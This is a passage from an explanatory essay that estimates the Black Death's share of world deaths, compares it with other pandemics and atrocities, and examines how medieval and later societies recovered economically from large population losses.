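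Historians could also make better use of existing sources. Dattani notes that most researchers work with one source at a time, making educated guesses about children, household size and evasion, and that few have combined sources and their uncertainties in a single statistical model. Such a model could treat parish registers, tax lists and pollen as separate, imperfect measurements of the same deaths, and weight each region by its population. It would give narrow ranges for places such as rural England and very wide ones for Bohemia and Finland, where no direct written evidence of the Black Death survives.

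## What share of the world died, and how other pandemics compare

The share of the world's population that died in the Black Death depends on the European death rate, how many people lived elsewhere, and whether plague reached them. According to Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023), there is no comprehensive estimate of the worldwide toll. The usual figure of about 10 per cent comes from adding up regional estimates, one of which is little more than a guess.

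### Adding up the regions

Fabiano counts deaths in three regions, each as a share of the world's population:

- Europe lost a third of its people, or 5.5 per cent of humanity.
- The Middle East and North Africa also lost a third, which adds 1.5 per cent.
- China lost a sixth, which adds 3 per cent.

5.5% + 1.5% + 3% = 10%

The European figure has the most evidence. For the Middle East, the historian Michael Dols estimated that plague killed a quarter to a third of Egyptians and a third of Syrians. Fabiano applies the one-third rate to the whole region, where records are scarce. He has no death rate for China, so he assumes it was half of Europe's.

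The sum can be redone with other death rates, because the figures imply each region's share of the world's population. If a third of Europeans were 5.5 per cent of humanity, all Europeans were 16.5 per cent. At a death rate of 60 per cent, the Europeans who died would have been 0.6 × 16.5, or 9.9 per cent of humanity. The table compares Fabiano's rate with the 38.75 per cent that Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama estimated for western Europe and the 60 per cent in the first edition of Benedictow's history. It keeps deaths in the Middle East and North Africa at 1.5 per cent of humanity.

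| Death rate in Europe | European deaths, as a share of humanity | Global share with no deaths in China | Global share with 3% from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| 38.75% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 10.9% |
| 60% | 9.9% | 11.4% | 14.4% |

The European death rate makes the most difference in this table. Raising it from 33 to 60 per cent adds 4.4 percentage points to the global share, while removing the Chinese deaths subtracts only 3. But historians have narrowed down Europe's rate more than China's, which could be anything from zero to a rate like Europe's. If a third of China's people died, their deaths would add 6 points instead of 3. Fabiano also links the two rates by setting China's at half of Europe's. Under that rule, if 60 per cent of Europeans died, China lost 30 per cent of its people and the global share rises to 16.8 per cent.

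If no one died in China, about 52 per cent of Europeans would have had to die for the Black Death to kill 10 per cent of the world's population, the threshold forecasters often use for a global catastrophe. Aberth and Benedictow would accept a rate that high, but Izdebski's pollen team would not. If the pollen team is right, the Black Death probably fell short of the threshold, unless it also killed many people in Asia.

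### Did plague reach China?

Fabiano includes China, reasoning that plague probably hit Asia hard because it came from there and Asia had more than half of the world's people. This inference is weak because the earliest known victims lived near Lake Issyk-Kul in Central Asia, far from the crowded provinces of eastern China, and plague can persist in wild rodents without killing many people.

Slavin (2019), in *Death by the Lake*, notes that everything known about fourteenth-century plague east of Crimea and the Caspian comes from tombstones in three cemeteries near the lake in the title. Deaths there rose above normal by about as much as in Europe between 1348 and 1350. Plague could evidently be as deadly in Central Asia as in Italy, but we cannot infer China's death toll from a few small communities. Slavin traces the modern debate to an 1893 book by Francis Gasquet, who thought plague began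 in China and Italian merchants brought it west through Crimea.

China suffered epidemics in the 1330s, 1340s and 1350s. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes*, a historical review, reports that plague killed up to 80 per cent of the people in Hubei province and that, partly because of plague, China's population fell from 125 million to 65 million between 1200 and 1350. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, another review, treats the Chinese outbreaks of 1333, 1344–1345 and 1353 as local events unrelated to the Black Death. Chinese records do not describe the symptoms, so they cannot show which review is right. A loss of 60 million people would exceed most estimates of the Black Death's entire toll, but it was spread over 150 years that included the Mongol conquest and several famines.

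The historian Monica Green makes a more careful case for plague in China in *The Four Black Deaths* (2020). Geneticists have found that the plague bacterium split into four new branches shortly before the Black Death. One branch caused the epidemics in Europe and the Middle East, and the other three spread elsewhere in Eurasia. Green argues that each branch caused its own wave of plague and that the waves began in the thirteenth century. She draws on Robert Hymes, a historian of China, who found reports of epidemics soon after Mongol sieges there. Chinese doctors of the period also began to describe large, pus-filled lumps, which could be buboes. Green adds that without Europe's written records, nobody would have known about the Black Death there until researchers began recovering ancient DNA. Missing records are therefore weak evidence that plague was absent.

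Green and the historian Nahyan Fancy think something similar happened in the Middle East, where they connect an outbreak in Baghdad with the Mongol siege of 1258. Brack, Biran and Amitai disagree in *Plague and the Mongol conquest of Baghdad (1258)?* (2024), after rereading the Persian, Syriac and Arabic sources. In their translation of the main Persian text, the epidemic struck before the Mongols arrived, while refugees were crowding into the city and food was running short. Another passage that Fancy and Green cite describes events three or four years later. Traders from nearby towns also came to sell food to the survivors and made large profits, which would be surprising if plague was raging in Baghdad. Fancy and Green have since defended their conclusions.

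The dispute about Baghdad weakens the parallel with China but does not show that China had no plague. A more direct objection comes from the bacteria in the Issyk-Kul graves, which belong just before the split into four branches. Brack and colleagues infer that the split happened in the fourteenth century. If so, the four branches cannot explain epidemics in China a hundred years earlier. That date may not be so certain, because an ancestral strain can keep circulating in rodents after new branches split off. Even if the split happened in the fourteenth century, plague could still have caused China's epidemics of the 1350s.

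Some of the thirteenth-century deaths may have had another cause. *Ancient DNA implicates Salmonella Paratyphi C as a candidate pathogen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports traces of this bacterium, which causes a fever similar to typhoid, in five of 15 people tested from six shared graves in Shanxi, in northern China. The researchers connect the graves with reports of severe fevers between 1213 and 1232, the period in which Hymes finds the first signs of plague. Fifteen people are too few to rule out plague elsewhere in China, but the study shows that a deadly epidemic during the Mongol invasions was not necessarily plague.

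If Green is right, the second plague pandemic was longer and deadlier than historians have thought, but the thirteenth-century deaths still would not belong in Fabiano's sum, which covers 1346 to 1353. Fabiano's 3 per cent depends on an epidemic in China in the middle of the fourteenth century, and there is little evidence of plague there at that time.

### India and sub-Saharan Africa

*The Black Death in Medieval India* questions the belief, held by Philip Ziegler and many other twentieth-century historians, that plague devastated India before it reached Europe. Western sources describe enormous losses, but Indian history shows little sign of them, and in these years the sultans of Delhi and their rivals were fighting wars and founding new states. The wars are not very good evidence against plague, since England and France kept fighting each other after 1348. The lack of Indian accounts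 is better evidence. An epidemic did destroy much of the Delhi sultan's army on a campaign in 1334 and 1335, but the disease is unknown, and it struck more than a decade before the Black Death reached the Mediterranean.

The case for sub-Saharan Africa is newer. Green cites the archaeologist Gérard Chouin, who with his colleagues has gathered evidence that populations shrank and people abandoned towns in West Africa in the late fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Marie-Laure Derat has looked for plague in Ethiopian texts, including religious writings. Brack and colleagues mention a hint of plague in Ethiopia before the Black Death: Ibn al-Nafis, a doctor from Damascus who died in 1288, described plague symptoms that a friend had seen there. Green presents the African evidence as raising questions that historians had not asked before. That caution seems right, because people also abandon towns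 because of war, drought or changes in trade, and a decline spread over a century is hard to attribute to one epidemic.

Fabiano's total includes no deaths in India or sub-Saharan Africa, so it could be much too low if plague reached those regions. By his figures, Asia had over half of the world's people, so losing a third of its population would have meant the death of more than a sixth of humanity. Nobody has produced evidence of deaths on that scale, but the records of Asia and Africa have gaps, and the deaths missing from them could outnumber the difference between the high and low estimates for Europe.

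### Muehlhauser's 9.7 per cent

Muehlhauser reaches nearly the same global share by a different method. He works out the lowest and highest death tolls he finds plausible, then takes a figure between them.

| Region | Lowest plausible deaths | Highest plausible deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 25% of 75 million = 18.8 million | 60% of 80 million = 48 million |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2.1 million | 5.0 million |
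| Rest of Asia | almost none | 15 million |
| Total | 20.9 million | 68.0 million |

He combines the totals with a geometric mean, which means multiplying them and taking the square root:

√(20.9 million × 68.0 million) = 37.7 million

Muehlhauser's estimate of 37.7 million deaths is the geometric mean of his low and high totals. It is about 1.8 times the low total, and the high total is about 1.8 times the estimate. A geometric mean suits estimates that differ by a large factor because the highest one has less influence than in an ordinary average, which here would be 44.4 million. The 37.7 million deaths are 9.7 per cent of humanity, which implies a world population of about 390 million. The low and high totals are then about 5 and 17.5 per cent of that population.

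The close match between 9.7 and 10 per cent is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Fabiano had read Muehlhauser's work and both rely on Dols for the Middle East. They also disagree about where people died. Applied to Europe alone, Muehlhauser's method gives 30 million deaths, or 7.7 per cent of humanity, compared with Fabiano's 5.5 per cent. Fabiano makes up the difference mostly with deaths in China. Muehlhauser calls large Asian death tolls "mere speculation" and includes 15 million only as an upper limit, whereas Fabiano thinks it unlikely that Asia escaped. The evidence so far favours Muehlhauser on Asia.

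Both authors would probably accept a range of 5 to 17 per cent. It is reasonable to say the Black Death killed about a tenth of humanity, but the evidence isn't precise enough to support arguments that depend on whether the true figure was 8 or 12 per cent.

### Where the figure of 200 million comes from

Many articles give a much higher toll of up to 200 million. When Muehlhauser checked in March 2017, Wikipedia's article on the Black Death opened with a range of 75 to 200 million and cited three news stories, none of which gave a source for its estimate. One story mentioned the World Health Organization in the same sentence as the 200 million, but Muehlhauser could not find that estimate on the organisation's website, which put the toll at 50 million.

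He then searched the academic literature. Many papers used the figure of 200 million, but nearly all made clear that it covered several plague pandemics, usually three, centuries apart. Every citation trail he could follow ended at "Fleas: The Lethal Leapers", an article by the photojournalist Nicole Duplaix in the May 1988 issue of *National Geographic*. Duplaix wrote that three pandemics had killed more than 200 million people, but gave no source. Later writers attributed that total to a single pandemic.

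The figure is implausible for the Black Death alone. Europe had about 80 million people, so even if all of them had died, plague would have needed to kill another 120 million elsewhere to reach it. Muehlhauser suspects the same mistake is behind the top of Beckstead's range of 17 to 45 per cent. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since 75 to 200 million deaths would be 17 to 44 per cent of a world population of about 450 million.

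Inflated figures still appear in scientific papers. *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* puts the European toll of the second plague pandemic at about 65 per cent of the population, or 80 million people. Both figures can be right only if Europe had more than 120 million inhabitants. Its population before the plague was close to 80 million, so someone may have mistaken the population for the death toll.

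### The Plague of Justinian

The first plague pandemic began in 541, when plague appeared in Egypt and spread around the Mediterranean. Historians call its first wave the Plague of Justinian, after the eastern Roman emperor at the time. Outbreaks continued until about 750.

Much of what historians believe about the death rate comes from the Greek writer Procopius, who claimed that more than 10,000 people a day died in Constantinople at the worst point. One modern researcher took this literally, assumed that the disease was the pneumonic form, and calculated that 244,000 of the city's 508,000 people died. Another assumed bubonic plague and estimated a death rate of 20 per cent. The historian Dionysios Stathakopoulos accepts the lower rate and applies it to a population of 400,000, which gives 80,000 deaths.

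Muehlhauser found no credible estimate for the whole empire, so he asked Stathakopoulos how to make one. Stathakopoulos suggested applying Constantinople's death rate to the empire's 28 million people:

20% × 28 million = 5.6 million

Muehlhauser estimates that the Plague of Justinian killed 2.7 per cent of humanity. The estimate leaves out deaths outside the Byzantine Empire, which would make it too low. But Fabiano reports that historians generally think Constantinople suffered most, so the rest of the empire probably had a lower death rate. He cites 2019 research by Lee Mordechai and colleagues, which found that the plague was not equally severe everywhere, even within the empire. If the provinces lost 10 per cent of their people instead of 20, the plague would have killed about 2.8 million people, or just over 1 per cent of humanity.

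Fabiano also calculates a deliberately pessimistic figure. If the first pandemic killed 20 per cent of the people in every region it ever reached, and those regions held about 20 per cent of humanity, it killed 4 per cent of everyone alive. He considers this almost certainly too high, but it is still below Muehlhauser's lowest estimate for the Black Death, so Justinian's plague very probably killed a smaller share of humanity.

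### The 1918 influenza and COVID-19

Estimates for the influenza pandemic of 1918 range from 17.5 million to 100 million deaths, even though many countries by then had censuses and death registers. A calculation from the 1920s gave about 21.5 million, and a paper from 1991 gave 25 to 39 million. In 2002 Niall Johnson and Juergen Mueller added up estimates from around the world and reached 48.8 million. They warned that records were missing or unreliable in large areas and that the true toll might be twice as high. The often-quoted 100 million comes from that warning, and Fabiano points out that they did not justify doubling the figure.

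In 2018 Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated only 17.5 million deaths. According to Fabiano, they showed that any toll above 25 million requires implausible assumptions. Children must have died at the highest rate, which contradicts the data from everywhere except India, and censuses around the world must have missed the fall in population. Estimates also depend on which year researchers treat as normal and whether they account for differences in death rates between age groups.

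Experts have not settled on the lower figure of 17.5 million deaths. Our World in Data still gave 50 to 100 million in 2023. Muehlhauser wrote before the 2018 study and chose 60 million, or 3.3 per cent of humanity. The lower figure, 0.9 per cent, would more than halve the starting point for his 15 per cent threshold. It would also make the 1918 pandemic weaker evidence that a modern society can absorb heavy losses.

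The official count of COVID-19 deaths is much too low, because many countries did little testing and do not record every cause of death. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, which also include people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed or because the economy suffered. For the period to the end of 2021, the World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths, *The Economist* 17.8 million and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation 18.2 million. *The Economist* kept updating its estimate, which reached 27 million by November 2023, or about 0.3 per cent of humanity. COVID-19 may have killed more people than the 1918 influenza if the lowest estimate for 1918 is right, but it killed a far smaller share of the world's population.

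### Comparing the death tolls

The next table adds to these figures the population collapse in the Americas after 1492 and, for comparison with war, the conquests of Genghis Khan. It draws on Fabiano, Muehlhauser and Our World in Data. The share for the Americas is based on an assumed world population of about 500 million in 1500, and the share for the Mongol conquests is based on an assumed world population of about 390 million.

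| Event | Period | Deaths | Share of people alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian | 541–544 | 3–6 million, perhaps more outside the empire | 1–4% |
| Conquests of Genghis Khan | 1206–1227 | about 37 million | 9.5% |
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 21–68 million | 5–17.5% |
| Population collapse in the Americas | 1492–1600 | 48 million | about 10% |
| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 17.5–100 million | 0.9–5.3% |
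| COVID-19 | January 2020 to November 2023 | about 27 million | 0.3% |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The figure for the Americas is the difference between about 54 million people before Columbus arrived and 5.6 million in 1600. A population can also shrink because people have fewer children, so this difference is not a count of deaths. War, conquest and slavery also contributed to the decline, so it is a poor guide to what disease alone can do.

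The Mongol figure appears precise only because Muehlhauser gives a single estimate instead of a range. He started from the work of Matthew White, who compiles death tolls for wars and atrocities, and then checked White's reasoning and sources. Deaths from the conquests may also be hard to separate from deaths from disease. If Green is right that plague followed the Mongol armies into China, some of the people missing from later population counts died of plague rather than in the fighting. Attributing China's whole population decline to the Mongols, and then adding a Chinese plague toll based on the same decline, counts some of the dead twice.

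### How the time window changes the ranking

Muehlhauser ranks only disasters that lasted three decades or less. The Black Death comes first, having killed 9.7 per cent of humanity, and Genghis Khan's conquests come second with 9.5 per cent. Three periods of upheaval in China follow: the An Lushan Rebellion of 755–763 (5.6 per cent), the Xin dynasty of 9–24 (5.3 per cent) and the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century (4.6 per cent). The Black Death is the only epidemic in the top five, and the 1918 influenza is sixth. The gap between first and second place is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so nobody can say with confidence that the Black Death killed a larger share of humanity than Genghis Khan's conquests did.

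Sudden disasters rank higher when we measure deaths over a shorter period. If we spread Muehlhauser's figure for the Black Death over eight years, it killed an average of about 1.2 per cent of humanity a year. His figure for the 1918 influenza averages about 1.6 per cent a year over two years, which would mean influenza killed faster. But the lowest estimate for 1918 gives less than 0.5 per cent a year, well below the Black Death's rate. Averages also understate the worst years of the plague, because it struck so many places in 1348 and 1349.

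Disasters that build up slowly rank higher over a longer window. Over a century, the collapse in the Americas has about as strong a claim to first place as the Black Death. The Mongol conquests also continued long after Genghis Khan died in 1227. Muehlhauser leaves out the later campaigns because their death tolls are hard to estimate and because the event would then last nearly a hundred years, but including them might well put the Mongols first. But a longer window would also add the plague of the early 1360s and later outbreaks to the Black Death's total. More recently, HIV/AIDS killed about 33 million people over roughly four decades, from 1981 to 2022, which is more than COVID-19 had killed by late 2023.

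When a pandemic lasts a long time, it is also harder to decide which population to divide its deaths by. Fabiano's table gives 0.6 to 4.4 per cent for the first plague pandemic, and he gives 10 per cent for the Black Death. The first pandemic lasted two centuries, so he divides its deaths by the 4.5 billion people he estimates were born during that time. His lower figure comes from a toll of 30 to 50 million. Dividing that toll by the roughly 250 million people alive in the year 500 gives 12 to 20 per cent, which would make the pandemic look worse than the Black Death. Neither calculation is wrong, but we can't fairly compare a share of everyone born over two centuries with a share of everyone alive in 1346.

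The problem is greater in prehistory. Besides the ancient population decline outside Africa, Fabiano lists a drop of 60 to 80 per cent in the number of men who passed on their genes, which began around 10,000 BC and lasted for perhaps three thousand years. He converts this into a fall of 20 to 25 per cent in the overall breeding population and ranks it above the Black Death. But men who left no descendants did not necessarily die young. If a few powerful men fathered most of the children, the number of men passing on their genes could have collapsed without an unusual number of deaths.

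The best time window for counting deaths depends on the question. A window of a few years works best for studying whether a society can keep its farms and government running, because survivors have little time to train replacements for the dead. Over a century, families can replace the people they lost if the deaths stop. For studying permanent collapse, a short window can be misleading because it leaves out the Americas, where the losses continued for generations.

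## What happened to societies that lost much of their population, and whether modern ones would fare alike

The Black Death made many survivors poorer for the first year or two. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) describes a breakdown of markets in which crops went unharvested and building projects stopped. Output per person in England fell by 6 per cent between 1348 and 1349. Real wages (wages adjusted for changes in prices) fell by about 20 per cent there in two years, and in Spain they were 9 per cent lower by 1350.

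Rising prices explain most of the fall in real wages, which seems odd when employers were short of workers. The survivors had more money per person and fewer goods to spend it on, so English prices rose by 27 per cent between 1348 and 1350, while the crown restricted pay. A worker on the same wage could then buy 21 per cent less, which is almost exactly the fall in the data. Florence let wages rise in the city, and unskilled workers there were earning 87 per cent more in real terms by 1350. It did not allow the same for farm labourers, and it fined labourers who left to look for other work.

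Administration suffered too. In some English dioceses, new priests died before anyone had recorded their predecessors' deaths. But many governments kept working. England issued its wage rules in 1349, while plague was still spreading, and France followed in 1351. San Gimignano's officials listed their salt taxpayers only two years after losing half the town or more. We know most about the places that kept good records, so these examples probably make medieval government look sturdier than it was.

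England and France paused the Hundred Years War and did not resume serious campaigning until 1355. Chroniclers mention very few revolts in France and the Low Countries in the decade after the plague. In 1358 peasants in northern France rose against the nobility, and in 1381 English rebels marched against high taxes and the labour they owed their lords, but neither revolt brought down the state. Jedwab and colleagues point out that both happened when lords were demanding more from workers whose bargaining power had grown.

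### The massacres of Jews

The worst violence of the plague years was against Jews, whom many Christians accused of poisoning wells. Jedwab and colleagues count at least 363 European towns that had Jewish communities just before the Black Death, and report that neighbours killed or expelled half of these communities. History Today's *Plague and Prejudice* says more than 1,000 communities were destroyed between 1348 and 1350, and describes mobs burning men, women and children in synagogues. The two counts may define a community differently.

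Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama compared 124 towns and found that those with more plague deaths were less likely to attack their Jewish residents. They argue that badly hit towns had the greatest need of these residents, who were far more literate than Christians and often worked as merchants, lenders and doctors. The pattern was strongest where Jews lent money, and it disappeared where there were other lenders nearby. It was also weaker close to places where people had earlier accused Jews of murdering Christian children. Towns that carried out massacres then grew about 30 per cent more slowly per century than towns that protected their Jewish residents, though the two groups of towns may have differed in other ways.

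A society under extreme stress may destroy some of the skills it most needs, but this does not always happen. Later medieval plagues did not set off massacres like those of 1348–1350, according to History Today, although new accusations of spreading plague appeared in cities such as Geneva and Lyon from about 1530.

### How England grew richer per person

Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020) estimates that England's population fell from 4.8 million to 2.6 million in the three years after plague arrived in 1348. Income per person, adjusted for inflation, was about £800 a year in the mid-1340s. Within five years it had passed £1,000, and by the end of the century it was close to £1,200, almost 50 per cent higher than in the mid-1340s.

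The economy as a whole still shrank:

4.8 million people × £800 = £3.84 billion

2.6 million people × £1,000 = £2.6 billion

Total income fell by about 32 per cent, but the population fell by 46 per cent, so average income rose. A numerical model in CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, a unit of an economics textbook, illustrates why such a gain tends not to last in a Malthusian economy. When 200 farmers work the land, each grows 855 kg of grain but needs only 500 kg to live, so the population grows until each farmer produces only 500 kg. If an epidemic then cuts the number of farmers back to 200, each survivor can grow 855 kg again, and the population starts growing again.

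Europe broadly followed this pattern. England regained its earlier population around 1600, according to the St. Louis Fed's *From Ye Olde Stagnation to Modern Growth in England* (2023). Population growth made labor cheaper, and *The Malthusian Trap*, a short introduction to the theory, reports that wages across the continent fell through the sixteenth century to their lowest point in 1600.

But English income per person did not fall back to £800. Our World in Data finds that the economy more than doubled in the two centuries after 1450, enough to support a growing population at about the same standard of living. If only the number of people had changed, the English of 1600 would have been as poor as their ancestors in 1340. England must have become more productive, so at least some of the gain in income outlasted the shortage of workers.

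Wage figures also exaggerate how well labourers did, because they record pay per day and people worked fewer days after the plague. Before 1348, England had between 20 and 27 holidays a year that fell on days other than Sunday, and by the mid-fifteenth century it had around 40. Some workers may have chosen more leisure because they could afford it. The historian John Hatcher doubts this explanation and thinks that many labourers could not find work all year round.

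The richest tenth of Europeans owned 65–70 per cent of all wealth in the early fourteenth century and about half by 1450, though these estimates rest mainly on Italian records. Serfdom declined in western Europe between 1300 and 1500, but landowners in eastern Europe imposed or tightened it after 1500. Scarce labour gives workers a reason to demand more and lords a reason to use force, and we cannot predict from the theory of land and population which of them will win.

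The economist Peter Temin, in the World Economic Forum's *What does the Black Death teach us about development?*, gives one explanation for why incomes stayed high. Landowners who could not find enough ploughmen switched from crops to livestock. Women could do more of this work, so their wages rose, and many of them went into service and married later. Later marriage meant fewer children, which slowed the population growth that would otherwise have pushed wages down. Jedwab and colleagues report the objections that late marriage was also common in parts of central Europe where the economy stagnated, and that poorer people in England seem to have married late a century before the plague.

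### Why Spain did not

Spain had a lower death rate during the Black Death than much of Europe, yet its income per person fell and did not recover in the fourteenth century. Economic historians think this happened because Spain was a frontier economy with plenty of land and too few people to work it. Having more land per person therefore helped the survivors little, and the loss of people damaged the trade on which many of them depended.

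The damage to trade illustrates an idea that goes back to Adam Smith. A large population can support a saddler, a locksmith and a dealer in dyes, and each becomes good at one job. When half the customers die, some of these specialists can no longer make a living, and people have to do more jobs they aren't good at. In England too, trade became more expensive and the wool trade declined, which may be why income per person rose less than wages did. After 1348, survivors in every country had more land per person and fewer people to trade with. The extra land was worth more than the lost trade in England and northern Italy, but not in Spain.

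### Which towns recovered

*Pandemics, Places, and Populations* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019), an earlier version of *Pandemics and cities*, tracked the populations of 165 European cities. For every 10 per cent of its people that a city lost to the plague, it was still 8.7 per cent smaller in 1400 than it would otherwise have been, so cities had recovered little in fifty years. The average city had returned to its former size by about 1500.

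Cities varied widely around that average. Barcelona regained its population in about 5 years, Lübeck in 10 and Venice in 25, while Winchester and Narbonne shrank and became unimportant. Cities on coasts, rivers or the crossings of old Roman roads recovered best. People moved to places where trade was easy and wages were high, and towns competed to attract them. Orvieto offered newcomers citizenship and ten years without taxes or military service. In York, the number of people admitted as freemen, with the right to trade, rose by 365 per cent in the plague year.

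Most of the newcomers to towns came from the countryside, since more people died than were born in medieval towns even in good times. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. Counties with fewer plague deaths lost more villages, apparently because their people left for better wages in places where more workers had died.

A town could therefore recover by drawing people from elsewhere, but a whole region could not do so as easily. When the researchers compared kingdoms and other states instead of single cities, they found that a death rate of 10 per cent left a region's cities 13 to 15 per cent smaller in 1400, so the losses had grown since the plague. The recovery of Venice or Barcelona is thus a poor model for a worldwide pandemic, in which every city would need newcomers at once.

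### How repeated outbreaks delayed recovery

Plague came back within a decade. *Emergence, global dispersal, and local adaptations of Yersinia pestis*, a review of research on the bacterium, traces the next wave to south-central Germany in 1356. It reached England in 1361 and killed an estimated 10 to 30 per cent of people in the places it struck, according to Godde and colleagues. Dozens more waves followed, and plague did not disappear from western Europe until 1744. It lasted about a century longer in the Ottoman Empire.

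Geneticists can now connect many victims with particular outbreaks. *A refined phylochronology of the second plague pandemic in Western Eurasia* (Keller, Guellil and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 new plague genomes, 11 of them complete, from burial sites in England, Estonia, the Netherlands, Russia and Switzerland. Radiocarbon dating often places a skeleton only within a span of more than 100 years, which might include several epidemics. The researchers narrowed these ranges using the bacterium's family tree. For example, if a victim died between 1340 and 1460 but carried a strain that first appeared around 1400, they could rule out the earlier half of the range. They tentatively matched 75 genomes, including 64 from earlier studies, with outbreaks that chroniclers had recorded.

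The bacterium split into many new branches between about 1450 and 1500, possibly because it had settled in new populations of wild rodents. Nield reports that the team also found new branches that appeared during the Thirty Years War and the Great Northern War and spread along the routes of soldiers and refugees. Plague and war seem to have worsened each other's effects, so it is hard to say how much of the damage each did.

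Repeated outbreaks can delay a population's recovery by decades or prevent it while they last. Suppose a country of 100 people loses 45 of them and then grows by 0.5 per cent a year. It needs about 120 years to get back to 100. A second wave that kills 20 per cent of the survivors adds another 45 years. If smaller outbreaks then kill 5 per cent of the population every decade, they cancel out its growth.

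Because England's population kept falling until about 1450, the 250 years it took to recover are a poor guide to how long a society would need after a single pandemic. Medieval Europe's survival is also more impressive because its people endured a long series of disasters. The repeated deaths probably kept wages high for longer by keeping the population small relative to the available land.

### Lasting harm in Egypt and Italy

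Real wages in Cairo fell during the century after the plague, and Egypt and Syria lost much of their export trade in textiles. According to the historian Stuart Borsch, whose explanation Jedwab and colleagues summarise, European farmers relied on rain and could give up their worst fields, but Egyptian farmers relied on canals and dykes that needed a roughly fixed amount of work each year. If a canal system takes 1,000 workers to maintain, it needs a tenth of a farming population of 10,000, but a fifth if that population falls to 5,000.

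After the plague, Egyptians could not keep up with the repairs. Fields flooded, harvests shrank, and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. The theory explains well why similar losses made English labourers richer and Egyptian ones poorer, but comparing two countries cannot rule out other causes, such as differences in how they were governed.

Northern Italy did well after the Black Death but badly after the plague of 1629–1630. The later plague killed about a third of northern Italians, a loss similar to the lower estimates for the Black Death in Europe. Alfani and Percoco (2019), in *Plague and long-term development*, studied 56 Italian cities and found that it permanently slowed growth in the worst-hit ones. They think it played a fundamental part in starting Italy's relative decline. Alfani and Murphy write in their survey, *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the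 Pre-Industrial World*, that epidemics that looked alike could have "deeply different consequences".

Competition may be one reason. In 1348 an Italian cloth town's rivals were losing workers too. By 1630 the Dutch and English economies were catching up with Italy's, and a town that could not fill its orders risked losing customers permanently. Italian incomes had begun to slip in the sixteenth century, so plague cannot have caused the whole decline. But slower growth throughout Italy would not explain why the cities with the most deaths did worse than the others.

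Both cases are evidence against the idea that societies simply recover. Neither came close to collapse, though, since Cairo and Milan remained large cities with working governments.

### The Americas after 1492

The peoples of the Americas fared much worse. Their numbers fell by about 90 per cent between 1492 and 1600, and they lost their largest states. The Spanish and their local allies took the Aztec capital in 1521, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. In 1532 the Spanish captured the Inca ruler, who had just won a civil war that an epidemic may have helped to start.

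Both empires fell within about 40 years of Columbus's first voyage, before much of the population loss, so the full 90 per cent loss cannot have caused their fall. Epidemics killed leaders and soldiers when an enemy was ready to take advantage, and the conquest that followed exposed survivors to forced labour, hunger and further disease. The population shrank by an average of about 2 per cent a year for more than a century, with hardly any chance to recover between losses.

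Nobody can neatly divide the toll between disease and conquest, because each made the other deadlier. In a hypothetical population of 100, if disease alone killed 60 people, and war, forced labour and hunger killed 30 of the remaining 40, 10 would survive. Disease would have killed twice as many people as conquest, but without conquest 40 would have survived instead of 10.

The history of the Americas is strong evidence that a population can lose nine tenths of its members without dying out, since millions of descendants of the indigenous peoples are alive today. It is also the clearest evidence that civilisations can end during an epidemic, but it doesn't show whether disease alone would have ended them, because they were also being conquered. Most of Europe faced no such conquest during the Black Death in 1348, and its states survived.

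### How much we can attribute to disease

We can separate the effects of plague on medieval European towns from other causes fairly well, because where it struck hardest seems to have been largely a matter of chance. About 80 per cent of people died in Trento and 45 per cent in nearby Verona, and Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama found no link across Europe between a city's death rate and its size, density or access to trade. If hard-hit cities later grew more slowly than lightly hit ones, plague is the most likely reason.

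This method works only for differences between towns. It cannot show the Black Death's effect on Europe as a whole, because there is no plague-free Europe to compare. Comparing whole countries is less reliable, because there are few of them and each had its own wars and rulers. Normandy's population collapsed between 1348 and 1360, and the historian Guy Bois could not work out how much of this was due to plague and how much to the armies that fought there. We can be fairly confident that plague raised wages in much of western Europe and shrank its towns for a century or more. Claims that it caused the rise of north-western Europe or the decline of Egypt are plausible but much less certain.

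### Land and trade in an industrial economy

If half the people in an industrial country died, the survivors would gain very little from the extra land. The economists David Weil and Joshua Wilde produced a formula for the size of this benefit, which Jedwab and colleagues apply to the Black Death. When labour and machinery can replace land fairly easily, it becomes:

income after ÷ income before = (1 − *s* + *s* × √(people before ÷ people after))²

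Here *s* is the share of a country's income that comes from land and other natural resources. The table shows how income per person changes when the population halves.

| Economy | Share from land and resources | Change in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Medieval Europe | 75% | +72% |
| Poor countries today | 30% | +26% |
| Industrial country | 5% | +4% |

The 30 per cent is Weil and Wilde's estimate. Jedwab and colleagues calculate that losing 40 per cent of the population would raise incomes by half only if the medieval share were about 75 per cent. The 5 per cent is an assumption meant to represent a country where few people live off the land.

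The formula leaves out the harm to trade and specialisation, where an industrial country has most to lose. Our World in Data argues that people today owe their living standards to "a large-scale collaboration of millions of workers". A medieval peasant could benefit from a neighbour's death by taking over the field, but an office worker gains nothing comparable when the people who grow food, refine fuel and repair the phone network die. Spain is probably a better medieval model for an industrial country than England, because in Spain extra land was worth little and lost trade mattered a great deal.

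Poor farming regions might fare more like medieval England. The poorest countries today have about the same income per person as medieval Europe did, and many of their people still grow much of their own food. Madsen, Robertson and Ye (2022) studied whether plague outbreaks widened price gaps between pre-industrial markets, as they would if traders stopped moving goods. They conclude that economic activity in poorer countries can be very resilient to a pandemic when governments do not impose lockdowns. But few farming regions are now as self-sufficient as a medieval village. Many depend on imported fuel, fertiliser and medicines, and would suffer if industrial countries stopped exporting them.

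### Specialists and networks

Industrial societies also depend on small groups of people with rare skills. If a waterworks relies on four engineers who understand its control system, and a pandemic kills half the population at random, the chance that all four die is 1 in 16. In a country with 100 such teams, about six on average would lose every member, and most of the others would be short of staff.

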